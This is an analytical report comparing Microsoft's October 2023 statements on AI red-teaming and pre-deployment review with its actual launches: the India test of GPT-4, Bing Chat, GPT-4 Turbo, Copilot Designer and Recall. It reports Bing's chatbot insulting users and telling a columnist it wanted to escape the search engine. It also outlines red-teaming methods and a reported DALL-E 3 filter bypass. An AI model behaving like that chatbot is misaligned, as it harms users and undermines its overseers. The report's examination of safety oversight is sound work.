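# Microsoft's October 2023 statements on AI red-teaming and pre-deployment testing, and whether its launches matched them

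## What Microsoft told the UK government in October 2023

*Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* is a 24-page document on how Microsoft tests and governs its artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The company published it in October 2023, days before the UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The section on testing before release mainly describes two safeguards. The AI Red Team, a group of specialists inside Microsoft, probes the company's AI systems for failures. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reviews the most capable models before deployment. The document also briefly describes how Microsoft tested Bing Chat, a search assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and launched in February 2023. The main Copilot launches and Microsoft's own large models came later.

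### The UK request and Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies for their safety policies in September 2023. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), the purpose was to increase transparency and encourage companies to share good practice. The request covered nine areas: managing risk as models grow more capable, evaluating and red-teaming models, sharing information, securing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), reporting vulnerabilities, labelling AI-generated material, researching risks, monitoring misuse, and controlling training data. The UK Government posted answers from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

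On 27 October ministers also released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what a good answer might contain. It covers frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The UK Government offered the non-binding guide as a "potential menu" and left companies to judge which practices suited them.

Microsoft answered as a company that got its frontier models from OpenAI, which it had worked with since 2019. OpenAI developed its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Microsoft used them in its own products and offered them to customers. Microsoft told readers to take its answer together with OpenAI's for a full picture. Its dependence on OpenAI was partly contractual. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, reported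 that the agreement with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks) and had capped the size of the models it could train. Those limits still applied in March 2024.

### From a new model to a released product

The process Microsoft described begins while OpenAI is developing a model on Azure. The two companies have agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one triggers a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which covers its use in later products and services. Staff then prepare what Microsoft calls artefacts, which are detailed records of how the companies have mapped, measured and managed the model's risks. These terms come from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology risk framework. Mapping means finding out what could go wrong, measuring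 means learning how often it does, and managing means reducing the risk. The artefacts cover adversarial testing and third-party evaluations "as appropriate", so artefacts with no outside evaluation could still fit Microsoft's description.

The joint board reviews these records. Its remit includes "model capability discovery", which means trying to find out what a new model can do. Microsoft said the board's processes began in 2021 and stressed that no law or outside commitment required them at the time.

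Microsoft then runs a second review by itself, which covers the model inside a product, along with its filters and instructions. Before release, the reviewers check that these mitigations are suitable and work. A model could pass the joint board and still have problems at this stage, since the same model behaves differently in a search engine and in a programming tool.

OpenAI's companion answer, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), gave the board a stronger role than Microsoft's did. OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above the threshold, which presumably means it can also refuse, while Microsoft wrote only of a review. OpenAI added that the board dealt only with deployment, not with earlier decisions such as whether to train a model of a given scale.

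The companies also described the board's history differently. OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment", while Microsoft wrote that the process had covered "several frontier models, including GPT-4". Both statements can be true if the board reviewed other models after GPT-4 and before October 2023. In that case, the process had existed for about a year or more before any model qualified for it, so the board had been reviewing models for much less time than readers would assume from the 2021 date.

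Microsoft described the board under the heading "Responsible Capability Scaling" and did not mention it in the section on testing, "Model Evaluations and Red Teaming". This separation is partly reasonable, because the board makes decisions and the tests supply evidence for them. But apart from the general reference to adversarial testing in the artefacts, Microsoft did not explain whether or how the AI Red Team's findings reach the board.

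### Red teaming and systematic measurement

Red teaming began as a security practice in which specialists imitate real attackers to find weaknesses. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to apply the method to AI. In an August 2023 post about the team, Microsoft said its testers now looked beyond security, at what happens when ordinary users with no bad intent receive harmful or false answers. In its October statement, Microsoft gave three examples of what a tester might look for in a language model: prompt injection, in which text from a user or a third party makes the system do something unintended; harmful content; and leaks of personal information.

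The testers work at two levels. At the model level, they probe the underlying model, such as GPT-4, to learn what it can do, where it fails and how people might misuse it. They can do this early, and the findings help decide which products the model suits. At the application level, they probe the finished product, which for Bing Chat meant the whole search experience, including the safety features Microsoft had built around GPT-4. This testing finds failures that the safeguards don't prevent, as well as new ones caused by connecting the model to other things, such as web pages.

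Testers also need to try the same prompt repeatedly. Conventional software generally returns the same output for the same input, but a generative model chooses its words partly by chance, so a prompt that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one the next time. If a prompt produces a harmful answer one time in twenty, independently at each attempt, a tester who tries it once will miss the problem 95% of the time. The chance of missing it is still about 36% after twenty attempts, and it takes around sixty to bring it below 5%. Microsoft addressed this by running several rounds of red teaming within one operation and automating part of the work.

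Even patient red teaming mostly shows that a failure can happen. It gives a poor estimate of how often users will encounter that failure, because testers deliberately try to cause it. Microsoft estimates frequency with systematic measurement, which scores the system's answers against fixed metrics and can show whether a new filter or instruction makes a difference. One metric is groundedness, the extent to which an answer agrees with the source material the system received. The scorer breaks the answer into claims and checks each against the source. If the source is a web page with a hotel's address and prices, and the answer adds the year the hotel opened, that claim counts as ungrounded even if the year is right. An answer that faithfully repeats a mistake on the page would count as grounded.

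Microsoft reported new metrics for harmful content, ungrounded content and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in Bing Chat, but gave none of the scores. It had partly automated the scoring and updated the process whenever the product or its mitigations changed.

### What Microsoft had done, what it did as a rule, and what it was still building

Some of the claims in the statement concern past conduct. Microsoft wrote that the joint board had reviewed GPT-4, and that before a limited preview, Bing Chat had gone through "extensive red teaming" of the model with OpenAI and then "numerous rounds" of testing as an application. In its August post, Microsoft wrote that dozens of experts had spent hundreds of hours on the new Bing before release. Microsoft published neither the dates of the tests nor their findings, so outsiders can judge these claims only by how the product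 behaved and what others later disclosed.

Microsoft made other claims in the present tense, as descriptions of standing practice. It said that before release, capability thresholds trigger a review and it checks the mitigations in its products. It also said that it red-teams products in several rounds, both before and after they ship. These claims are the easiest to test against later events, since a single release that skipped the procedure would contradict them.

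The most cautious wording concerns work in progress, and can be compared with the voluntary commitments that Microsoft and six other companies accepted at the White House in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) included internal and external red teaming, but only for models more powerful overall than the existing frontier. It gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier, so GPT-4 itself was not covered. In *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, Microsoft (2023) went further and made promises about all "high-risk systems", whatever model they ran on.

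| Subject | Microsoft, July 2023 | Microsoft, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk products | "will ensure" red teaming before deployment by experts independent of the product team | "implementing processes to ensure" red teaming by the AI Red Team |
| Highly capable models that Microsoft trains itself | "will organize" testing by outside experts before release | "building out external red-teaming capacity" so as to be ready for such testing |
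| Results | "will share summaries" with key stakeholders, as appropriate | No account of any summaries in the section on red teaming |

The October wording is not a retreat from the July commitment, since Microsoft described its work on outside testing as consistent with that commitment and three months is a short time to build a testing programme. The wording shows that the AI Red Team did not yet cover every high-risk generative product, or at least that Microsoft was not ready to claim it did. *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), the Microsoft post that accompanied the statement, says the team "helps to red team high-risk AI systems" and gives as an example its recent work on Bing Image Creator, which built on OpenAI's own testing of DALL-E 3. Incomplete coverage by this one team would not by itself have broken the July promise, which other testers could satisfy if they were independent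 of the product group. Microsoft set no date for completing either piece of work.

Later evidence is mixed. The founder of Microsoft's AI Red Team wrote in a column for SC Media that the team had tested more than 100 generative AI applications, including every flagship Copilot and every flagship model on Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to customers. This is an insider's account, and "flagship" is a different category from "high risk". An outside study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Microsoft came fourth with 73.3%. It did not earn the point for red teaming that covers every risk area named in the White House commitments; only OpenAI and Anthropic did. Because the study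 relied on published information, a zero can mean that a company did not disclose its work or that it did not do the work.

### Gaps in the account

Microsoft did not disclose the capability thresholds, which weakens the standing claim about the joint board because nobody outside the two companies can tell whether a given model should have gone to the board. The statement has no rule for deciding whether an updated version of a reviewed model counts as a new frontier model or a minor change. The UK guide had suggested thresholds based on "specific, testable observations", precise enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one.

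The document also contains no test results and no list of the models besides GPT-4 that the board had reviewed. Microsoft did not name the board's members or explain how they reach a decision. It also did not give its criteria for classing a product as high risk, although its plans for the AI Red Team depend on them.

Microsoft's largest omission was that it did not say what happens if the board finds a model unsafe, if the two companies disagree, or if a team releases a model without review. It mentioned a Responsible AI Council that deals with difficult questions, co-chaired by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, but did not say that the council would handle a failed or missing board review. For the joint board, Microsoft offered neither preparations to pause development or deployment when agreed mitigations were not in place nor ways for outsiders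 to verify that the company follows its own policy, although the UK Government had asked companies to consider both.

### How outside assessors rated the answer

Within days, 15 researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, compared six companies' answers with the UK guide. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published their review, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They divided the guide into 42 practices and gave each company two points for meeting a practice, one for perhaps meeting it and none for failing. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each scored 75%, behind Anthropic at 82% and ahead of OpenAI at 74%, Amazon at 58% and Meta at 48%.

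The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls excellent. Microsoft lost points mainly on responsible capability scaling, where they said it "simply refers" to a policy that OpenAI had not yet finished. That is a little harsh, since the same section describes the joint board and its thresholds, but the complaint holds for everything that happens before deployment. Microsoft and OpenAI were only one point apart on an 84-point scale. The reviewers were also grading what the companies had written, so a company could score well with a policy it did not follow.

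The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers regard smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival, gave a harsher verdict. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares judged that none of the companies' policies came close to adequate. He and his colleague Matthew Gray both ranked Microsoft below Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and above Amazon and Meta. Gray described Microsoft as an experienced technology company "along for the ride with OpenAI". He was wrong that Microsoft never brings up biological risks, since its statement mentions biosecurity once, in passing, among the topics for outside testing of future models. He was right that Microsoft did not discuss catastrophes or nuclear risks. Gray also doubted that anyone could learn much from such documents in isolation, and thought that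 a meaningful assessment would have to look at the companies' track records.

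## The India test and the launch of Bing Chat, 2022 to 2023

Microsoft's October 2023 claims about past conduct concern GPT-4 and Bing Chat. Bing Chat opened in limited preview in February 2023, but users in India had been talking to a forerunner well before then. Former OpenAI employees later alleged that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on those users without the joint board's approval.

### A complaint on Microsoft's support forum

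On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Gupta wrote that it "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. Mollman (2023) reproduced some of the replies in a Fortune article, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. The title quotes part of the chatbot's answer when Gupta threatened to report it. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resemble what journalists got from Bing almost three months later.

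Semafor found another forum user who wanted the bot removed or "fixed completely". The customer service representative handling the posts asked whether the problem involved Bing.

The complaint drew little attention until February 2023, when Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic pointed it out. By then Bing's hostile replies were front-page news. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had just written on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

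Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. A spokesperson described Sydney as a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. Microsoft gave Futurism a slightly different version, in which the testing had begun "more than a year ago".

Microsoft gave a date for the start of the test but did not name the model that was answering Indian users two years later. A reader could easily conclude that Gupta had used older technology than the new Bing's, though Microsoft did not quite claim that. The company had access to GPT-4 by November 2022. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a paper on the product's safety work, dates the first analyses of the model to late summer 2022. Microsoft waited until March 2023 to confirm that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, as GeekWire reported, so in February outsiders had no official basis for comparing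 the two chatbots.

### The evidence that the test used GPT-4

The allegation became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before its release, without the joint board's approval. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the Times article, and that it concerned what "some employees believed". Kokotajlo was passing on what colleagues thought. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4 and that a predecessor of the joint board had approved the release in early 2023.

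At that point Shaw's denial deserved some weight, because Microsoft knew which model it had been running and Kokotajlo had no direct way to check. Later reporting contradicted Microsoft. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published an excerpt from her book about OpenAI, based on insiders' accounts. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had failed to tell his directors.

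Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported more details in the New Yorker in April 2026, after more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays their findings. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

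Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, also reported that Microsoft had reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The report is second-hand and does not quote the confirmation or make clear whether Microsoft also conceded that the test lacked the board's approval.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave the most recent account when she testified in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. She cited the India test as a deployment that went ahead without the board's approval, though she thought the model itself posed no great risk. The website SarkariForms reported her testimony, in which she also said the slow erosion of OpenAI's safety teams had prompted her to leave.

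These people differ in what they know first-hand. Microsoft knows the model, and the members of the joint board know what they approved. McCauley knew what Altman had not told the directors, but she learned of the test from someone else. Campbell's is the strongest of the personal accounts because she worked on safety at OpenAI and testified under oath, though she could have heard about a skipped review without being involved in it. The accounts may also overlap, since Kokotajlo, Hagey's insiders and the New Yorker's interviewees moved in the same small circle. If they were repeating one story, their agreement adds little evidence.

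A confirmation from Microsoft would be stronger evidence, since it came from the other company and against its own interest. If Madhyamam reported it correctly, it settles that the India test used GPT-4. It is slightly less certain that the test lacked approval, but Shaw's defence makes this likely. He argued that the test had not used GPT-4, and the only approval he mentioned was for the 2023 release. If the test did use GPT-4, his defence identifies no earlier approval that covered it.

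### What the Musk trial could settle

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, its president Greg Brockman, Altman and Microsoft. He told the court that only keeping AI away from profit-seekers would keep it from "killing us all", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). His narrower legal claim was that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission to which he had donated. Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the jury should decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its responsibilities to donors. She rejected a further claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

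Safety still came up repeatedly in testimony. The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reports that the judge had warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a debate about it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer argued in closing that Musk had attached no restrictions to his donations and that OpenAI's leaders had never committed to keeping the business a nonprofit. None of this required the jury to decide whether Microsoft needed the joint board's approval in India or had received it. Campbell's account therefore remains one witness's sworn testimony, on which no court has made a finding.

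### The joint board in 2022

Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" seems to conflict with the October 2023 statement, in which Microsoft counted GPT-4 among the models covered by the joint board's process. If Shaw was right, an earlier body handled GPT-4. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft dated the "processes" to 2021 and never gave a date for the board itself. But a reader in October 2023 would have assumed that the same board had done the work since 2021.

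The change of review body does not excuse the India test. By Microsoft's own dates, the review process was in force at least a year before Gupta's complaint, and Hagey reports that a joint committee was ruling on GPT-4 features that same winter.

The October statement made two events subject to review, a "first release" and a "downstream deployment", and its wording is loose enough for Microsoft to argue that a small experiment inside a search engine was neither. However, the February 2023 launch was also limited to a select group of users, and Shaw emphasized that the predecessor body had approved it. It is hard to see why a preview for people on a waiting list needed approval and a test on people in India did not, especially since the Indian users, according to the New Yorker, did not know that they were using GPT-4.

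Hagey also reported a second problem with approvals. In winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Toner was not a neutral party, since she was among those who began documenting Altman's conduct before the directors dismissed him in November 2023. On this account, the committee was not simply approving everything put to it, and Hagey's account, as summarised, does not include any release of the other two enhancements. But even OpenAI's own directors could be wrong about what the committee had decided, and outsiders, who had only the companies' public statements, were less able to find out.

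In a video deposition shown in court, Toner said the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's (2026) live report for The Verge. Toner also said there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety. She was probably referring to the joint board. If so, GPT-4 was reviewed when the board's methods were at their roughest, since OpenAI called it the first deployment to qualify for review.

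### Testing before the February launch

Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and gradually let people in from a waiting list. By its own account, the launch came after about half a year of work on GPT-4. In early testing with OpenAI, testers used the model without added safeguards and deliberately tried to produce harmful responses. Later rounds of testing covered the search product.

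Microsoft's August 2023 post counted dozens of experts and hundreds of hours for the product alone, excluding work on the base model and the usual software security checks. Hundreds of hours is a lot of work for a search feature, but it allows for few long conversations. If the team had spent 500 hours only on two-hour chats, it would have held 250 of them. A failure that occurs in one long chat in a hundred would then have had about a 92% chance of appearing at least once. For a failure that occurs in one in a thousand, the chance would have been about 22%, yet ten thousand such chats among users would produce around ten cases of this rarer failure. The real testers also had to cover security, privacy and false answers, so they would have held far fewer than 250 long chats.

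Automated measurement can fill some of that gap, and Microsoft built a suitable system. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful. A program then played the user in those conversations with Bing, and GPT-4 labelled the results under guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely matched human ones. Microsoft used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content. By the time of the launch controversy, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had written that teams had built "bespoke measurement pipelines". But the simulated conversations are described in a paper last updated in April 2023, which calls the system "updated", so Microsoft may have added them after the launch. Microsoft also did not say how long the simulated conversations were.

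Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023) summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal article reporting that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4. According to the summary, the warning concerned inconsistencies in the model in general. The summary does not mention hostility or long conversations. The Journal also described rivalry between the partners. It reported that OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before it began public testing of ChatGPT. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing, while others thought Bing could learn from how the public used it.

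### Hostile replies and the limit on turns

The best-known failure came about a week after the launch. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, Bing wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that the exchange had left Roose "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened". Other users also had disturbing conversations with the chatbot.

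Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, each consisting of one user message and one reply, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Jordi Ribas, who led search and AI at the company, explained that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model" and give its answers an unintended tone. This makes technical sense because Bing sent the recent conversation back to the model with each new message, so earlier strange exchanges could influence its next reply. A turn limit stops that build-up without changing the model.

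The limit also prevented long conversations that were going well, and Microsoft later experimented with different caps. Length may not explain every case. Gupta traced the rudeness in India to a comparison with another robot, which suggests that provocation alone could cause it. Bing soon began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney, regardless of the conversation's length.

In the October statement, Microsoft listed the limit on turns, along with content filters and links to sources, among the steps it had taken to manage Bing Chat's risks, but it left out the order of events. Microsoft had been more open in the April paper, where it wrote that it learned about the problem "during the preview period".

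### Missed failures and accepted ones

Microsoft described its testing in some detail, and the hostile replies do not show that it skipped that testing. The April paper points to a gap in coverage, since testers had not grasped what long conversations did to the model. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, made a stronger claim when he told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That goes too far, since a tester could talk to a chatbot for two hours. It would have been more defensible to say that a lab could not try everything that a large number of users would.

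Microsoft knowingly accepted some problems. It wrote in the April paper that unsupported answers had been more common in early evaluations for calculations, financial data, exact dates and prices. It released the product anyway, with links to sources and a warning to check them. This was a defensible choice for a preview, and Microsoft disclosed it. Whether it also knowingly accepted the hostility depends on who had seen the Indian complaints. Parakhin's tweet and his later correction suggest that the people running the launch had not. OpenAI's warning weakens that excuse but doesn't remove it, because Microsoft could have known that the model was inconsistent without knowing that it insulted users.

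To justify the preview, Microsoft argued that some failures appear only in real use, so the safest way to find them is to start with a small group and fix problems before a wider release. It called the first week a learning experience, according to ThePrint's *Microsoft defends new Bing, says AI chatbot is work in progress*, and was changing the product daily. The Decoder, a technology news site, raised a broader argument in Microsoft's favour that large AI models can fulfil their promise only if developers build them together with society.

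Critics replied that Microsoft should have done more of the testing in the lab. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats an earlier recommendation that Microsoft and OpenAI test new products more cautiously in the lab before releasing them to the public. Semafor's writer found it "bewildering" that Microsoft had not caught the more obvious flaws. The company had already had to withdraw Tay, a Twitter chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, and Scott described Tay as a catalyst for Microsoft's safety work.

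The preview served the purpose Microsoft had stated, since users found a serious failure within days and the company limited Bing before opening it to everyone. The India test could have served the same purpose. Users there had also found hostile replies and had reported them on Microsoft's own website, but Microsoft did not use this early warning because nobody who understood the complaints passed them to the team preparing the launch.

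## GPT-4 Turbo and the Copilot launches after the statement

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, less than two weeks after Microsoft told the UK government that capability thresholds trigger a review by the joint board. The model was cheaper than GPT-4 and accepted much longer documents. Microsoft soon offered it to Azure customers and later used it in its own assistant. The model was therefore an early test of the practice Microsoft had just described. Most of the evidence about that test comes from a dispute inside OpenAI.

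### Murati's testimony

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports on her video deposition, which the court played during the Musk trial. Murati said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a new model to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

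Peters did not name the model. The New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Windows Central relayed an earlier Wall Street Journal account of the same exchange, based on screenshots purportedly from Murati's Slack messages. That account also named GPT-4 Turbo and said that OpenAI's top lawyer had denied giving the advice. It called the reviewing body the "joint safety board", whereas Peters described it as OpenAI's own.

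Murati now runs a competitor to OpenAI, which gives her some interest in the matter. But she told the court that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and Lopatto noted that she had wanted him back after the directors fired him. If the screenshots are genuine, her account also predates her company. Her testimony is good evidence that Altman misreported the lawyers' view, but weaker evidence that he did so knowingly, since he could have misunderstood Kwon.

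Altman gave only a general reply in court. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed four witnesses, including Murati, who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

### Whether the board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo

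On Murati's account, the board did review the model. The day after the jury saw her deposition, Molo told the court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, according to Piedmont Exedra. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion is not evidence that the release went unreviewed, and Murati, who had first-hand knowledge, contradicts the assumption.

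The review probably took place before the release, because OpenAI was still preparing the model when Altman made the remark and a precautionary review would have had little point after the release. The reports of Murati's testimony do not include a date or describe what the board examined or decided. The court did not resolve the matter because the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026).

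Molo's version seems to merge this episode with the India test. Microsoft exposed users in India to GPT-4 in 2022, very likely without the board's approval. In 2023, Altman gave a wrong reason for skipping a review of GPT-4 Turbo, but the review went ahead anyway. The two are easy to confuse because both added to the directors' distrust of Altman. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the India deployment as one of the red flags that led to his dismissal, and Murati sent the directors her memos soon after the exchange about GPT-4 Turbo.

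Microsoft's statement that a threshold "triggers" a review suggests that the review is nearly automatic. In practice, somebody had to decide whether the threshold applied to a particular model, and at OpenAI a remark about the lawyers' opinion could apparently have settled the question. Altman's claim was plausible because there was no published rule for updated models. GPT-4 Turbo was a new version of a model that had already been reviewed, so a lawyer could reasonably have concluded that it did not need another review. The process worked because Murati doubted what Altman had told her and checked.

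Microsoft had its own reason to insist on a review, because using GPT-4 Turbo in its products would count as a downstream deployment under its own description. The testimony does not show whether Microsoft's members of the board noticed that OpenAI might not submit the model. This episode and the India test suggest that the board relied on each company to submit its own models, and that one company might not know when the other had failed to do so.

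### Bing Chat becomes Copilot

Microsoft renamed Bing Chat as Copilot on 15 November 2023, nine days after the GPT-4 Turbo announcement. It was already using the name for other products. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with a company's emails and documents, had gone on general sale to large businesses on 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit. Microsoft later gave the name to an image generator and a line of Windows laptops. These products had different risks, so even a good test of one was little evidence about the safety of another.

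Microsoft described the rules for all of these launches in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published in May 2024. Before deployment, teams must map, measure and manage a product's risks, and experts inside the company give high-impact uses an additional review. The report recommends a controlled release to a limited number of users, then further releases in phases, so that Microsoft can be confident of a product's behaviour "before a wider audience accesses it". It also calls for monitoring, incident response and a technical way to roll a product back. For high-risk generative products, Microsoft wrote that "we implement processes to ensure" red teaming by experts independent of the product team. The report presents this red teaming as existing practice, whereas the October statement had described it more like work in progress.

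### What a failure after launch can prove

Products with millions of users fail in public even when well tested, so a failure alone is weak evidence that the maker skipped testing. Suppose a company skips proper testing for one launch in five, and an embarrassing failure follows 95% of those launches and 80% of the rest. After such a failure, the chance that the company skipped proper testing rises only from 20% to about 23%.

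The type of failure matters much more. If a flaw is so basic that it appears in only 5% of tested launches but 60% of untested ones, finding it raises the same 20% probability that the launch was untested to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an obscure attack that took specialists months to find should count for less than a weakness any competent reviewer would check for. Even when the flaw is basic, testers may have reported it and managers released the product anyway.

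Proof of whether testing took place, and what it found, would have to come from inside the company. It could include dated test plans, the results reviewers saw, records of who approved the release, and testimony from the people involved. The case against Microsoft over India is stronger than any of the Copilot cases because former OpenAI staff said that a specific approval was missing.

### Copilot Designer

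Bing Image Creator, later renamed Copilot Designer, uses OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to make pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft had documented more testing for this product than for most. In October 2023 it cited its red teaming of the product as progress, and it had begun to label the images automatically as AI-generated. By then the news site 404 Media had reported that users were making pictures of cartoon characters flying planes towards the Twin Towers.

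Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, began testing the company's image tool in his own time, though he did not work on it. In December 2023 he reported what he believed was a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's directors to withdraw the model, and he later said Microsoft's lawyers had told him to take the letter down. In January 2024, after sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general. 404 Media had traced some of those images to a group that used Microsoft's image tool.

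Microsoft replied that a senior product leader had passed Jones's report to OpenAI, and that its own teams had found his technique did not bypass the filters in any of its image products. It added that he should have used its internal reporting channels before going public. OpenAI also said the technique did not bypass its safety systems.

This answered Jones's complaint about a bypass, but in March 2024 he complained more broadly to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's directors that the tool added harmful content to harmless requests. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexualised woman beside the wreck. He asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop rating its Android app as suitable for everyone. CNBC reproduced several of the scenes he described, including teenagers with assault rifles. Within days Microsoft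 had blocked some of the prompts, such as "pro choice", though CNBC found that "car accident" still produced violent images.

Jones's findings do not show that Microsoft skipped the red teaming it had cited. OpenAI had acknowledged in its safety documentation for DALL-E 3 that early versions could add sexualised imagery nobody had asked for, so its testers knew about this kind of failure before the launch. But Microsoft published no figure for how often it happened. Releasing the tool would be easier to defend if one "car accident" picture in a thousand came out this way than if one in ten did. Without that figure, Jones's complaint raises more doubt about the decision to keep the product available than about whether anyone had tested it.

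The reporting channels worked only partly. Microsoft forwarded Jones's December report and investigated it, but blocked the prompts only after CNBC had published them. Jones told CNBC that the product team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day and dealt with only the most egregious problems. In December 2023, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler wrote about a Canadian artist who had reported a prompt that produced gruesome pictures of politicians. Microsoft's bug programme rejected the artist's report because the problem did not count as a security vulnerability.

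### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main selling point of its new Copilot+ PCs. The feature takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds and lets the user search the snapshots in ordinary language, for instance for a chart from a meeting last week. Recall analyzes the snapshots on the computer rather than sending them to an OpenAI model in the cloud, so it was mainly a test of Microsoft's own product review and had little to do with the joint board.

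At the launch Microsoft stressed that the snapshots stayed on the device and that users could delete them or exclude apps. It did not describe any security tests. It planned to ship Recall with the first machines on 18 June, switched on by default, without first testing it with Windows Insiders, the volunteers who normally try new Windows features early. Microsoft labelled the feature a preview, but the plan fit poorly with the advice on limited release that it had published the same month.

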